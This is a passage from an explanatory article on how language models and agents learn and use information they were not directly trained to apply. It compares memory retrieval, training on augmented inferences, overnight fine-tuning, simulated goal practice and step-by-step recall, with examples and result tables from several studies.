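Here φ(q) and φ(m) are the two vectors. The top of the fraction is the sum of their entry-by-entry products, and the bottom is the product of their lengths. The score is 1 for vectors that point the same way and 0 for perpendicular vectors. The system then returns the K texts with the highest scores. *Auto-Dreamer* (Ye, Liu and colleagues, 2026) uses this rule for an agent's memory, with K set by how many entries fit in a fixed number of tokens.

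A very crude encoder could have one entry for each word, equal to 1 if the text contains the word and 0 if it doesn't. "Who taught Aristotle?" and "Plato taught Aristotle" have three words each and share two, so their similarity is 2 ÷ (√3 × √3) = 0.67. The same calculation for a small invented store gives:

| Stored text | "Who taught Aristotle?" | "Suggest a macaron recipe" |
|---|---|---|
| Plato taught Aristotle | 0.67 | 0 |
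| The user wanted a bread recipe | 0 | 0.41 |
| The user is allergic to tree nuts | 0 | 0 |

With K = 1, the first query retrieves the relevant sentence. The second retrieves the bread recipe and misses the allergy, which matters because macarons contain almond flour. Real encoders also match related words, but the problem remains whenever the connection between two texts is a fact that neither contains.

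Some systems search by more than similarity. *RippleMem* (2026) also uses word matching and structured cues, then follows links from the memories it finds to related ones. The initial search still depends on what is in the query.

### Experiences that resemble the new task

*Beyond Retrieval* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested whether agents can reuse old experiences on new tasks as well as recall them. Agents running on DeepSeek-V4-Pro completed tasks on websites, in workplace software and in everyday apps. The researchers stored 623 successful runs, then created 2,391 new tasks that kept the procedure of a stored run but usually changed details such as the person, file or date. For each new task, a search program found the five most similar runs, and the model picked one after reading short descriptions of them.

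| How the agent's stored run was chosen | Tasks completed | Share kept |
|---|---|---|
| No stored run | 38.4% | 0% |
| At random from the five | 44.8% | 25% |
| The most similar of the five | 56.1% | 69% |
| By the model, from the descriptions | 62.3% | 93% |
| By an oracle | 64.1% | 100% |

Real retrieval thus kept nearly all of the oracle's benefit, as long as the model checked the search results before using one. But every new task came from a stored run, so the store always held a close match. The new tasks also needed the same procedure as the old ones, so they differed less from what the model had seen than a reversed fact does.

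Even when agents had the right run, their success depended on how it was presented. In the table, the agents with a stored run received a short note listing the procedure, when it applies, which details to look up again and what to check at the end. Agents that received the complete run instead finished only 51.6% of the tasks. When many details differed between the old and new tasks, these agents used an outdated value on 46.9% of tasks, compared with 10.9% for agents with the note. A complete run raised success by 26.9 points when no details had changed but by only 2.2 points when many had.

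### Experiences that matter only after an inference

In *Keep It InMind*, Li, Du and colleagues (2026) tested the opposite case. Each of their 125 tasks pairs a fact about a user with a later request that doesn't mention the fact but whose right answer depends on it. For example, a user who owns a cat asks whether lilies would make a good centerpiece, and many lilies are toxic to cats. They discarded 700 of their 1,000 candidate tasks because the fact and the request were so alike that the similarity could reveal the connection.

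In one experiment, each fact appeared in a long series of conversations, followed by another 38 sessions. The test then consisted of a direct question about the fact and, separately, an indirect request that depended on it. With the fact in its context, GPT-5-mini handled 84.0% of the indirect requests correctly. With each of six memory systems instead, it handled between 3.2% and 14.4%. Plain similarity search did slightly better, at up to 16.0%.

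The systems still had the facts, since they answered 76% to 100% of the direct questions. But when the request was indirect, they placed the relevant fact in the context at most 12% of the time. An encoder with eight times as many dimensions per vector found more of the facts, but most of the gap between direct and indirect requests remained.

The study has no score for GPT-5-mini without memory, so the share kept is uncertain. It would be at most 16 ÷ 84, or 19%, if that score were zero. The share is probably lower, because the best search program found the fact only 6.4% of the time, so most of the correct answers cannot have depended on that fact. GPT-5-mini also judged the answers, and the test did not penalize unnecessary warnings, but neither weakness could plausibly explain a gap of almost 70 points.

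Searching repeatedly did not help much either. One of the six systems could search up to fifteen times per request, and scored 4.8% with one encoder and 7.2% with the other. To find the mention of the cat, it would have had to search for something like "does the user keep a cat?", which it would do only if it had already recalled that lilies are toxic to cats.

Chopra, Chintalapudi and colleagues (2026), in *Thinking Ahead*, designed a method that makes such guesses:

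1. A language model imagines several steps that the user might take after the request.
2. The system searches its memory for each imagined step as well as for the request itself.
3. The model revises the steps in light of what the search found, and the system searches again.
4. The process stops when a round finds little that is new.

Suppose a user is thinking of joining a sports league. One imagined step is to check whether they are fit enough, which leads the system to a record of knee pain from running. The model then searches for facts about gentler sports. The researchers tested the method on 535 requests, each requiring three to five facts that had low similarity to the request. It found nearly three times as many of the needed facts as the best alternative.

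That result may not carry over to the lily problem. A language model wrote the requests and chose the facts they required, and Li, Du and colleagues warn that tests built this way favor connections that models already make easily. They took most of their own connections from public documents, such as food safety guidance. Their test appeared two months after *Thinking Ahead* but did not include that paper's method.

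Repeated search seems to help more with reasoning than with recall. *REMem* (2026) reports that an agent searching step by step through a graph of dated events beat leading memory systems by 3.4 percentage points on recalling events and by 13.4 points on reasoning about them.

Li, Du and colleagues also tried removing search. After each conversation, a model updated a profile of the user, at most 200 lines long, and the whole profile was included in the context for every request. This method scored 68.8%, about four fifths of the score with the needed fact supplied. It works only while the important facts fit in the profile, and the model has to choose which facts to include before the request arrives. Retrieval was attractive partly because it seemed to avoid the need to guess which facts would matter.

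### How many results to use

Retrieving more results makes it more likely that the right one is among them, but it also brings in more irrelevant text. The most harmful results may be those that are partly relevant. *Understanding and Mitigating Inference-Time Overreliance Using Agentic Memory* (2026) examined queries that a model answered correctly without memories, and compared those it still got right after retrieval with those it then got wrong. The errors were concentrated where the query and the memory shared some of their words. Memories with little overlap had little influence, and those with high overlap usually applied to the query. This is worrying for latent learning because an old experience that is relevant to a different task will often match it only in part.

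Nearest-neighbor language models provide more direct evidence on the number of results. These models don't place old text in the context. They adjust each prediction using the words that followed similar passages in the past. For every token in a body of text, such a model stores the token and the network's internal state just before it. To predict a new token, the model finds the k stored states closest to its current state and calculates

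p(token) = λ × p(token | neighbors) + (1 − λ) × p(token | network)

Each neighbor adds weight to the token that followed it, in proportion to exp(−d), where d is its distance from the current state (leaving out a scaling constant). Suppose that after "The zebras near the pond" the network gives "is" a probability of 60% and "are" 40%. Two neighbors at distance 1 were followed by "are", and one at distance 2 was followed by "is". The neighbors then give "are" a probability of 84%. With λ = 0.25, the combined probability of "are" is 0.25 × 84% + 0.75 × 40% = 51%, so the correct verb is now the more likely one.

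Liu and Kim (2026), in *Does Episodic Memory Help Close the Lexical Frequency Gap*, used this method to study rare words. Language models often judge grammar worse when a sentence contains unusual words, even though the grammar is the same. The researchers gave models pairs of sentences, one grammatical and one not, and checked which sentence the model found more probable. Guessing would score 50%. For GPT-2 XL, a model with 1.5 billion parameters, adding 16 neighbors changed the scores as follows:

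| Type of grammar | Common words | Rare words | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Subject-verb agreement | 96% → 95% | 71% → 83% | 25 → 12 |
| Questions with words like "who" and "what" | 93% → 93% | 69% → 74% | 24 → 19 |
| Relative clauses | 89% → 95% | 41% → 70% | 48 → 25 |

In a smaller model trained on the kind of language children hear, the gaps narrowed by 40% to 55%. Retrieval therefore helped most where the network was weakest, but never closed the gaps completely. For rare words, 16 neighbors always worked better than 1 or 1,024, probably because a single neighbor is unreliable and the thousandth is barely related to the sentence.

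The type of similarity also mattered. Searching by meaning alone mostly didn't help and sometimes lowered the scores. For rare words, random examples with the right sentence structure were at least as useful as the closest matches without it. An encoder that mainly captures topic could therefore miss the examples a task needs.

This is weaker support for episodic memory than it may seem. Liu and Kim cite a 2025 study by Nishida and colleagues in which nearest-neighbor models did not get better at predicting rare words in ordinary text. The method also can't make the inferences that latent learning requires, because it only favors tokens that came next in similar passages. Storing "Aristotle" as the word after "Plato taught" doesn't make the model more likely to answer "Plato" when someone asks who taught Aristotle.

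### When to store and when to search

In *A neural network model of when to retrieve and encode episodic memories*, Lu and colleagues used a small network to explain why people seem to use episodic memory selectively. The network predicts the next step in invented events, such as a visit to a coffee shop where the weather determines the barista's mood. It has a working memory for the current event, a store of snapshots from earlier events and a gate that controls how strongly it retrieves them. The network receives a reward for a correct prediction, a penalty for a wrong one and nothing for answering "don't know".

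After training, the network retrieved mostly when it was uncertain, such as when the researchers had wiped its working memory halfway through a story. When it already had the information, retrieval helped little and could replace a correct detail with a wrong one. An earlier brain imaging study found a similar pattern in people watching the second half of a television episode. Those who had seen the first half a day earlier showed stronger signs of retrieval than those who had just watched it.

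The network also waited longer to retrieve when mistakes cost more. If a correct prediction earns 1 point and a wrong one costs c, guessing with a probability p of being right pays off only if

p − c × (1 − p) > 0, which means p > c ÷ (1 + c)

Guessing is always worthwhile when wrong answers carry no penalty, but with a penalty of 4 it is worthwhile only if the guess is more than 80% likely to be right. The network then benefits from gathering more evidence about which memory applies before retrieving one.

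The network predicted better when the researchers saved one snapshot at the end of each event than when they also saved one in the middle. The middle snapshots contained less information, but they often matched the network's state early in the second half more closely, so the network recalled them instead of the complete ones. The researchers chose these storage rules, so the network did not learn when to store snapshots.

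A language agent that searches only when uncertain can miss information it needs. It would have missed the user's nut allergy, because a model that knows how to make macarons has no reason to be uncertain about the recipe. Lu and colleagues' network always faced the same kind of prediction and could learn to recognize what it was missing, but an agent that needs latent information often has no sign that anything is missing. Even with the right experience at hand, an agent may not use it. In *LatentGym* (2026), Claude Sonnet 4.6 played ten number-guessing games in a row and kept starting with a binary search from 1 to 1,000, even though the answer was always one of the same three numbers.

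### What summaries leave out

A store that keeps every experience grows without limit. *Always-On Agents* (2026), a survey of agent memory, notes that such stores also gather noise and can leak private details. Many systems therefore consolidate their memories, replacing detailed records with shorter, more general ones.

Auto-Dreamer is a language model trained to do this between tasks. While an agent works, another model writes short notes on each session. Every eight or ten sessions in the main tests on simulated household tasks and science experiments, Auto-Dreamer collects the new notes and any older ones that the agent has recently used. It can look up the full records behind them, and it then writes a fresh set of notes to replace the whole group. Anything it leaves out disappears from the agent's searchable memory. Its training reward is

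reward = U(all notes) + α × [U(all notes) − average U(some notes removed)]

where U is the agent's performance on a set of practice tasks and α sets the importance of the second term. That term is large when removing notes hurts performance, so it discourages notes that repeat one another.

Ye and colleagues trained Auto-Dreamer only on the science experiments. On new experiments, the agent succeeded 41.1% of the time with Auto-Dreamer, 34.1% with the best competing memory system, and 28.7% without memory. Auto-Dreamer's notes came to about 6,900 tokens, one twelfth as many as the competing system's. Its lead was smaller on the kinds of tasks it hadn't been trained on, at 60.2% to 58.4% on household tasks and only 0.3 points on websites.

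Generalizing can discard details the agent needs. In one failure, the agent had to examine an alarm clock under a desk lamp, with the clock on one desk and the lamp on another. The trained version of Auto-Dreamer had replaced the locations with general advice on how to examine an object, and the agent kept searching the wrong desk. The agent did better on tasks of this type with notes from an untrained version, which kept more of the specific details.

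The latent learning problem recurs in the external store. Auto-Dreamer learns to keep whatever helps with its practice tasks, so its training doesn't reward keeping a detail that only some other task would need. *Memory That Looks Forward* (2026) cites a related finding that systems that select memories for usefulness systematically forget constraints, such as an allergy. Its own system uses importance only to rank memories, never to delete them.

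Repeated rewriting can destroy even information that an agent needs for familiar tasks. Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Useful Memories Become Faulty When Continuously Updated by LLMs*, took 19 visual puzzles that GPT-5.4 could solve without any memory. They had the model write lessons from the correct solutions and revise the lessons after each puzzle. After ten rounds, it could solve only about half of the same puzzles. When it wrote its lessons from all the solutions at once, it still solved every puzzle, so the repeated revisions caused the damage.

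In further tests, agents that could choose whether to keep, delete or summarize each experience mostly kept the originals, and were about twice as accurate as agents that had to summarize everything. Auto-Dreamer's results are compatible with this, since it works in batches and can check the original records. It also did worse on the science experiments when it rewrote its notes after every session. Keeping the originals alongside any summaries therefore seems safer for latent learning, though this leaves a larger store to search.

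### The tests nobody has run

Nobody appears to have repeated the codebooks or simple reversals tests with a real search program in place of the oracle. Such a program would probably keep most of the oracle's benefit on the reversals, unless the store held many other sentences about the same entities.

Retrieval could be harder for the codebooks than it looks. The exercise "K17, encode D C D" shares its identifier with all 129 training documents for that codebook, and only 65 of them include the definition. Five documents picked at random from the 129 would include the definition about 97% of the time, but similarity search favors the texts most like the exercise. Those are other encoding exercises, and the ones for K17 never use C or D. The program might therefore return five close matches without the definition the model needs.

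It is also unclear how well a model would learn to use retrieved documents if the search often failed during training. The search never failed for the models that Lampinen and colleagues trained with an oracle.

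## Working out implications during training

A system can avoid searching for an old experience by working out in advance what might follow from it. While "Plato taught Aristotle" is in its context, a model can easily conclude that Aristotle's teacher was Plato. If it then trains on this conclusion as well as the original sentence, it can later answer the reversed question from its weights alone. Adding rewritten or inferred versions of the training data to the training set is usually called augmentation. The new sentences all follow from the old ones, so they add no information about the world, but they put the existing information in a form the model can use to answer later questions.

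### Training on the model's own inferences

Lampinen and colleagues tried this in their comparison of fine-tuning with in-context learning, using a language model to write the extra data. In local augmentation, the model received one sentence at a time and wrote rephrasings and simple inferences. The prompt included examples, such as inferring from "trillips are taller than zax" that zax are shorter than trillips. In global augmentation, the model received the whole training set and had to state everything that followed from combining one document with the others. If one document said that dogs are mammals and another that mammals are warm-blooded, the model could add that dogs are warm-blooded. The researchers then fine-tuned Gemini 1.5 Flash on the original and generated text together.

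On the reversed facts about celebrities, ordinary fine-tuning had scored close to zero, but augmented fine-tuning did about as well as having all the facts in context. It did better than context on the nonsense reversals, the syllogisms, and many questions in the semantic structure test. One likely reason is that the model wrote the local inferences it trained on with a single short sentence in view, while in the in-context test it had to find the right fact among many unfamiliar words. Fine-tuning may also have made the nonsense words more familiar.

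Augmentation also worked better when the researchers made each sentence a separate training example. If "trillips are taller than zax" comes just before "zax are shorter than trillips" in the same example, the model can predict the second sentence from the first, so it learns little from the second. This is similar to the contextual shadowing described earlier.

Augmentation can only add inferences that the model can make. Category holdouts, which were hard even in context, stayed hard. Results were also mixed for procedures. When the researchers taught the model an invented way of transforming mathematical expressions, adding a note that identified the type of expression helped if the note came before each answer, but not if it came after. The benefit therefore probably came from the model writing the note first during the test. Augmentation also fell short on factual questions in Chaudhry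 and colleagues' stricter test, which required a model to write out its answers.

With these methods, the model still makes the inference in context, and training then stores the result like any other explicit fact. Gradient descent itself does not get better at latent learning.

### Reversing the text

In 2024, Golovneva and colleagues used an early form of augmentation that needed no inference. A program reversed the order of the words in each training text, and they trained models on both versions, which doubled the number of training tokens. Like masked training, this gives a model practice at predicting A from B.

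Simply reversing the word order turns "Mary Lee Pfeiffer" into "Pfeiffer Lee Mary", so the model learns the name backwards. On an artificial reversal task, a model trained this way scored 96% when names had two words but 2% when they had five. Both scores rose to 100% when a program reversed the sentence but kept each name intact. A model given ordinary training scored zero.

The method was less successful with richer text. After training on invented biographies, a model could name 99% of the people from all six details but none from a birth date alone. The name came last in the reversed biographies, so the model had apparently learned to predict it from all the details together. For a model with 1.4 billion parameters trained on ordinary text, the method raised accuracy at naming a real celebrity from a parent's name only from about 1% to 3.6%.

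### Many versions of the same fact

O'Neill, Kirkby and colleagues (2026), in *Can a Language Model Continually Learn Facts in its Weights?*, compared repetition with variety. They trained Qwen3 models with 4 and 8 billion parameters on invented facts, such as that Zorvathine is a metal that melts when cooled below −10 °C. Some models were trained on the same sentence repeated in two fixed formats. Others were trained on 24 varied examples, each of which was a rewording of the fact, a question and answer about it, a consequence of it in some situation, or a contrast with common knowledge.

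The researchers then asked new questions, such as whether a Zorvathine vessel would stay solid while holding liquid nitrogen. Under strict grading, the model had to give the right conclusion, which is that the vessel would melt. Lenient grading also accepted an answer that only stated the fact. The difference shows how often a model could state a fact without using it:

accuracy gap = lenient accuracy − strict accuracy

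This gap was 26 to 28 percentage points after repetition and 3 to 4 points after varied training. Unlike the latent learning gap, it compares two scores that were both measured without the fact in context. Both gaps show that the model has stored information it can't use.

Training on varied examples seems to make a fact more usable even for tasks that the examples leave out, which is closer to real latent learning than training on the answers. To test whether variety helps only because some examples contain the kind of conclusion the test asks for, O'Neill and colleagues trained a model on 24 examples that merely recalled or restated the fact. The gap still fell from 27.4 to 5.4 points. Training eight times as long on the repeated sentence brought no consistent improvement on questions that required using the fact.

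The smaller model also retained facts better when it learned them from varied examples. The researchers taught it twenty facts one after another and then asked about the first nineteen. Strict accuracy was 1% when they taught each fact by repeating one sentence and 46% when they used varied examples. With a second set of facts, the figures were 2.9% and 36.8%.

A further experiment separated the training of the old fact from that of the new ones. The model learned one fact and then ten others, and the researchers tested it on the original:

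| Training on the original fact | Ten later facts repeated | Ten later facts varied |
|---|---|---|
| Repeated | 9.0% | 47.8% |
| Varied | 7.8% | 44.2% |

Whether the model could still use a fact depended on how it learned later facts, and hardly at all on how it had learned the original one. Repetition seems to teach a model to answer almost anything with the newest fact. For old facts that the model could no longer use at all, 69% of its wrong answers contained something from a later fact. The weights still partly retained the old facts, since the sentences stating them typically kept 69% of the probability increase they gained when the model first learned them.

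Training on one repeated sentence changed the weights more than varied training did, which may explain part of varied training's advantage. But after varied training on twenty facts, the model's average score on a small set of general tests fell from 81% to 62%.

### Training on the day's conversations

Dennis, Shabahang and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Inference-Only Deployment*, used paraphrases to move an assistant's memories into its weights overnight. They compared this with compaction, in which an assistant replaces a long conversation with a summary when its context fills up. Their method has three stages:

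1. A language model reads the conversations and lists the facts worth remembering.
2. It writes 20 short exchanges about each fact, of the kind the user might have later.
3. The system trains a small set of additional weights on these exchanges.

The researchers simulated ten long conversations about software projects, each with three follow-up conversations. In the compaction condition, the assistant summarized its context to a sixth of its length before each follow-up. Afterwards they asked Qwen2.5-7B about the original conversations. The trained version had no text from those conversations in its context.

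| What the model had | User's preferences | Corrected mistakes | Project facts | All questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No memory | 31.8% | 9.1% | 7.7% | 11.8% |
| A summary, after three rounds | 62.0% | 36.3% | 31.5% | 36.8% |
| Overnight training | 94.3% | 74.6% | 78.2% | 80.4% |
| The full original conversation | 91.1% | 93.0% | 89.3% | 90.1% |

Compaction is a weak baseline because each summary permanently discards details. Dennis and colleagues did not test a system that keeps the full conversations and searches them, which might have done well on direct questions such as where the project limits its request rate. Those questions also resemble the training exchanges, so the result is stronger evidence about retention than about latent learning.

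Dennis and colleagues avoided overwriting old facts with new ones by training a fresh set of additional weights each time, on facts from every conversation so far. The trained model's accuracy stayed at 80% to 82% as the follow-up conversations accumulated, which looks much better than the forgetting that O'Neill and colleagues found. But the system has to keep its old records, and each night's training takes longer than the last. Dennis and colleagues did not measure whether the training harmed the model's general abilities.

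### Practicing other goals in simulation

Agents can prepare for future tasks too. Someone walking to a coffee shop might notice a turning that leads to a grocery store and imagine taking it. Carvalho, Hall-McMaster and colleagues (2025) suggest in *Preemptive Solving of Future Problems* that people learn from such imagined detours, and they based a training algorithm, Multitask Preplay, on the idea.

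The agent learns a function Q(s, a, g), which estimates the future reward for taking action a in situation s while pursuing goal g. After an action that earns reward r and leads to situation s′, the simplest form of training moves Q(s, a, g) toward

r + γ × max Q(s′, a′, g)

where the maximum is over the possible next actions a′, and γ is a number below 1 that makes distant rewards count for less. An older algorithm, Dyna, already adds simulated experience to this kind of training, but only for the goal that the agent was pursuing. Multitask Preplay works as follows:

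1. The agent replays a stretch of a past run in which it pursued goal g.
2. At each point, it picks other goals g′ that it could have pursued from there.
3. It simulates pursuing each of them, using a model of the environment.
4. It updates its estimates for both g′ and g from the simulated steps.
5. It also uses the original run to update its estimates for other goals.

Suppose the turning is ten moves from home and the grocery store is two moves past it. The simulation reaches the store and earns a reward of 1. If γ is 0.9, the last move is worth 1 and the one before it is worth 0.9. Further updates carry this value back along the path the agent actually took, until the first move from home is worth 0.9¹¹, or about 0.31. When the agent later needs groceries, it can choose the action with the highest value at each step without planning a route.

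In the fifth step, the algorithm carries value back across several moves only where the agent's actual move was also its best guess for g′, because the moves in a run may not suit another goal. Walking past the turning to the coffee shop, for example, doesn't show how best to buy groceries. The algorithm also lowers its estimates for actions that never appear in the run, since it could otherwise overrate them and have no data to correct the error.

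Carvalho and colleagues tested people for signs of preplay in maze experiments with 100 participants each. Participants practiced fetching some objects, then had to fetch another one near a practiced route. They reused part of the practiced route 62% of the time, even though a shorter route existed, and made their first move sooner when they did. They also started faster from a junction on a practiced route than from an unfamiliar place with an equally long route ahead, even when nobody had told them beforehand which object they would need.

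These findings fit preplay, but people might also react faster because a place is familiar, or avoid unknown routes because they seem risky. Carvalho and colleagues call their evidence indirect. In a maze with a new shortcut, their algorithm followed the old route on 99.5% of trials, compared with 63% for people and 39% for a standard planning algorithm. People may therefore combine prepared routes with fresh planning.

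The agent results are clearer. In Craftax, a two-dimensional game modeled on Minecraft, the researchers trained agents on varying numbers of maps and tested them on 10,000 new ones. As the number of training maps grew, Multitask Preplay came to generalize best, while Dyna and the methods without simulation leveled off at lower scores. Multitask Preplay and Dyna had the same amount of simulated experience, so the gap between them came from the choice of goals to simulate. However, the agents received a perfect simulator and a list of the goals available at each moment, both of which a real agent would have to learn.

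### What preparation costs

The amount of preparation grows with the number of possible tasks, whether or not anyone ever needs them:

training examples = documents × tasks per document × wordings per conclusion

A system that prepares for 20 tasks on each of 1,000 documents and writes each conclusion in 24 ways must generate and train on 480,000 examples. If users then ask 500 questions, at least 19,500 of the 20,000 prepared conclusions go unused, whereas retrieval would need 500 searches. Conclusions that combine two documents add much more work, since 1,000 documents form 499,500 pairs. Dennis and colleagues' experiment had a similar imbalance, with 183,393 training examples for 1,146 test questions, or about 160 per question.

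A training example and a search don't cost the same, so a fair comparison has to count computation. Han, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Synthetic Mixed Training*, estimate the cost of preparation as

C ≈ 2MD + 6ND

where M is the number of parameters in the model that writes the new text, N the number in the model that trains on it, and D the number of tokens. Their largest run used a 70-billion-parameter writer, an 8-billion-parameter learner and 700 million tokens, all derived from 265 short stories. That comes to 1.3 × 10²⁰ operations, or 18.5 hours on one Nvidia H100 chip running at its full rated speed.

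Their retrieval system found 128 passages for each question, reranked them with an 8-billion-parameter model and gave the best eight to another model of that size. If each passage has 500 tokens, the two models process 68,000 tokens of retrieved text per question, which takes about 1.1 × 10¹⁵ operations. At that rate, preparation uses less compute overall after about 120,000 questions, or roughly 450 per story. Without the reranking, it does so only after about 2 million questions. Preparation can therefore save compute for a company manual that thousands of people consult, but is unlikely to for one person's old emails.

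A system can also prepare conclusions without training on them. Lin, Snell and colleagues (2025), in *Sleep-time Compute*, had models draw inferences from a text before any question arrived and keep them in the context as notes. With ten questions about the same text, this cut the average number of tokens per question by a factor of 2.5, counting each token written while the user waits as ten written earlier. The savings were smaller with fewer questions per text.

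### Guessing which tasks will matter

In their latent learning paper, Lampinen and colleagues object that augmentation requires someone to decide in advance which tasks to prepare for. In their own earlier experiment, for example, the local prompt showed the model how to reverse a comparison, and the model was then tested on reversals. In other cases, it is less obvious which implications will be useful. From the fact that a user owns a cat, a model might infer that lilies are dangerous in that home, but it could equally draw inferences about vacations, furniture or allergic guests, and the list has no natural end.

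The evidence supports the objection. Lin and colleagues found that preparation helped most when the question was easy to predict from the text. Multitask Preplay did worse when objects no longer occurred together in regular patterns, which made practicing a nearby goal less useful. Trying to make augmentation more efficient can also narrow what it covers. Tang, Wang and colleagues (2026) report in *SPA* that systems trained by reinforcement learning to write useful examples produced less varied text as they generated more of it. A small set of carefully designed prompts, used on a large scale, did better.

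Augmentation doesn't have to cover every task to help, though. Restating a fact in varied ways helped O'Neill and colleagues' models apply it in situations that the training data never mentioned. Han and colleagues found that practice questions about medical records improved a model's answers about the short stories, apparently by teaching it to recall what it had read. Some of the benefit of augmentation therefore comes from a general skill that doesn't depend on predicting which questions will be asked.

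Retrieval avoids the guessing but can fail to find the relevant memory, as it usually did in the test with the cat and the lilies. A model that had worked out the implications of the cat beforehand might have stored a warning about lilies. Lampinen and colleagues accept this point and expect retrieval and working out implications during training to complement each other.

Han and colleagues' results bear this out. They compared retrieval with training on a mixture of rewritten documents and practice questions with explained answers:

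| Documents | Model | Retrieval alone | Training alone | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short stories | Llama 3.1 8B | 65.3% | 68.2% | 69.7% |
| Short stories | Qwen3 8B | 69.2% | 70.1% | 73.6% |
| Medical records | Llama 3.1 8B | 70.0% | 71.2% | 80.3% |
| Medical records | Qwen3 8B | 73.7% | 76.7% | 82.3% |
| Financial reports | Llama 3.1 8B | 48.0% | 52.6% | 54.3% |
| Financial reports | Qwen3 8B | 58.8% | 55.5% | 60.2% |

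Earlier kinds of augmentation had leveled off below retrieval on the short stories, no matter how much text the researchers generated. The new mixture beat retrieval in five of the six comparisons, and combining the two was best in all six. But these questions are about a known set of documents, so it is fairly easy to anticipate them and to search for the relevant text. Both methods could still fail on a request that nobody foresaw and that shares no words or subject with the fact it depends on.

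## Reasoning step by step over stored knowledge

A language model can also retrieve knowledge from its own weights, without a separate search program, by writing out its reasoning before it answers. Everything it writes joins its context, so a fact it recalls in one sentence is available for in-context learning in the next.

The small transformers that failed the codebooks test, for example, could recite a definition and could use one that appeared in their context, so reciting it before encoding might have been enough. Syllogisms are similar. To find out whether dogs are warm-blooded, a model can write "dogs are mammals" and then "mammals are warm-blooded", and each sentence starts from a word already in its context. Reversals are harder, because "Who taught Aristotle?" supplies the end of the stored sentence and the model needs the beginning.

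Balesni and colleagues' models already did this with two invented facts, after training on hundreds of worked examples of the same two-step pattern.

### Training a model to search its own weights

Chaudhry and colleagues tried to teach Gemini 2.5 Flash a more general version of this skill, in three stages:

1. The model learned new facts. The researchers fine-tuned it on 7,140 documents about 350 invented categories, mixed with its original training data for reasoning and following instructions so that it would keep those skills.
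2. It imitated example reasoning traces, the text that a model writes before its answer. Another Gemini model, which had the correct answers, wrote traces for ten questions, and the researchers discarded any that ended in a wrong answer.
3. It practiced by reinforcement learning. The model wrote its own traces for 974 questions, and training strengthened those that led to correct answers.

The instructions for the example traces allowed the writer to recall only facts about whatever it was currently considering. While considering France, it could recall that France's most famous landmark is the Eiffel Tower, but not that the Eiffel Tower is a landmark in France. If those facts did not lead to an answer, it had to propose other candidates and check them one at a time. It also had to make occasional confident mistakes and then correct them.

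Reinforcement learning can improve recall even without reasoning, so a fair comparison has to allow for this. In *Beyond Reasoning*, Yang, Zang and colleagues (2026) rewarded models for immediate, correct answers to factual questions. Llama 3.1 8B's accuracy on one set of real Google queries rose from 30% to 46%, although none of the test questions concerned facts from the training questions. The models had mostly not learned new facts, since before this training they could usually find the same answers within 256 attempts. Chaudhry and colleagues therefore also gave their comparison models reinforcement learning, but without reasoning.

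### Results by type of question

One comparison model trained on only the original documents, and another also trained on augmented data. A third condition placed all the documents in a model's context at test time.

The main measure was the F1 score:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall)

Precision is the share of the model's answers that are correct, and recall is the share of the correct answers that the model lists. A model can get a high F1 score and still fail at latent learning, but the separate score for held-out answers led to similar conclusions.

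| Kind of question | Facts used in all three stages | Facts used only in the first stage |
|---|---|---|
| Syllogisms | Reasoning far better than augmentation and close to context | Reasoning about as good as before, augmentation no better than fine-tuning |
| Reversals with another route to the answer | Reasoning far better than augmentation | Same pattern |
| Questions about a category with only one stated fact | Reasoning far better than augmentation | Same pattern |
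| Strict reversals | Augmentation better than reasoning | Reasoning better than augmentation but far below context |

The last column comes from a second set of 7,140 documents with different invented names. The model read these documents in the first stage, but the researchers did not augment them or use them in the later stages. During reinforcement learning, a trace might mention an inference about the second set, and rewarding that trace would teach the model the inference. To prevent this, the researchers gave each set its own opening phrase in the prompts, which kept names from one set out of the model's reasoning about the other.

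Augmentation's failure on the second set shows only that training on inferences about some documents did not teach the model to make inferences about others. Augmenting the new documents as well would probably have helped, but it would have taken extra work. Reasoning needs no such preparation for each new document, but it takes extra computation for every question. The experiment shows that the reasoning skill transfers to new facts. It does not show whether the skill transfers to new kinds of inference, because the new facts were arranged much like the old ones and the questions were of the same types.

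On strict reversals from the first set, augmentation probably did better because it had added the test answers to the training data.

### Proposing names and checking them

The fictional celebrities from the original reversal experiment provide a cleaner test of strict reversal. In the first stage, 60 of the 120 celebrities appeared only with the name before the description. In the later stages, the model practiced naming 30 of these from their descriptions, and the researchers tested it on the other 30.

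The model that had only been fine-tuned failed completely, even with 16 attempts per question. Its training had included producing every name, so the ability to produce a name is evidently not enough for a model to give that name in response to the right description.

The reasoning model did better, although it still usually failed on a single attempt and remained well below the model with the facts in context. In one successful trace, the question describes a free-diver who swam with the Kraken. The model goes through people it has learned about:

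1. It proposes a name, such as Cassidy Hammond, which does not require the description.
2. It recalls that Hammond was an architect who designed a floating city. This goes from name to description, the direction in which it trained.
3. It compares that description with the one in the question. Both are now in its context.
4. They don't match, so it proposes someone else.

Eventually the model generates the name Dominic Mullins, recalls that he swam with the Kraken, and gives his name as the answer. It never has to recall a name from a description. This is like finding the owner of a phone number by reading through a directory sorted by name until the number appears.

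The number of checks grows in the same way. With N candidates in random order and no repeats, the model has to check (N + 1) ÷ 2 of them on average, which is about 60 for 120 celebrities and 500,000 for a million people. In the trace, Mullins was the 23rd person the model considered, and by then it had returned to four of the others. Clues can shorten the search. For example, a model looking for Aristotle's teacher could start with Greek philosophers. But the method works only if the model proposes the right name.

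Errors in checking also accumulate. If the model stops at the first apparent match and its errors are independent, its chance of success is

p × a × (1 − e)^w

where p is the chance that it would eventually propose the right name, a the chance that it accepts that name, e the chance that it accepts any given wrong name, and w the number of wrong names it checks first. Suppose p is 80%, a is 90% and e is 1%. With 22 wrong names before the right one, the model succeeds 58% of the time. With 500, it succeeds less than 1% of the time.

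The published trace contains signs of such errors. The model credits two people with the same series of mystery novels and two others with unearthing the same ancient city, so at least one memory in each pair is probably false. These mistakes don't affect the answer because none of the four is a diver. The model also goes through eight more people after finding a match, although Chaudhry and colleagues describe it as stopping when it finds one.

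An earlier installment of *Physics of Language Models*, from 2023, concluded that models fail completely at this kind of inverse search. The newer result shows that the failure is not complete when the set of candidates is small, although the model still has no way to look up a name directly.

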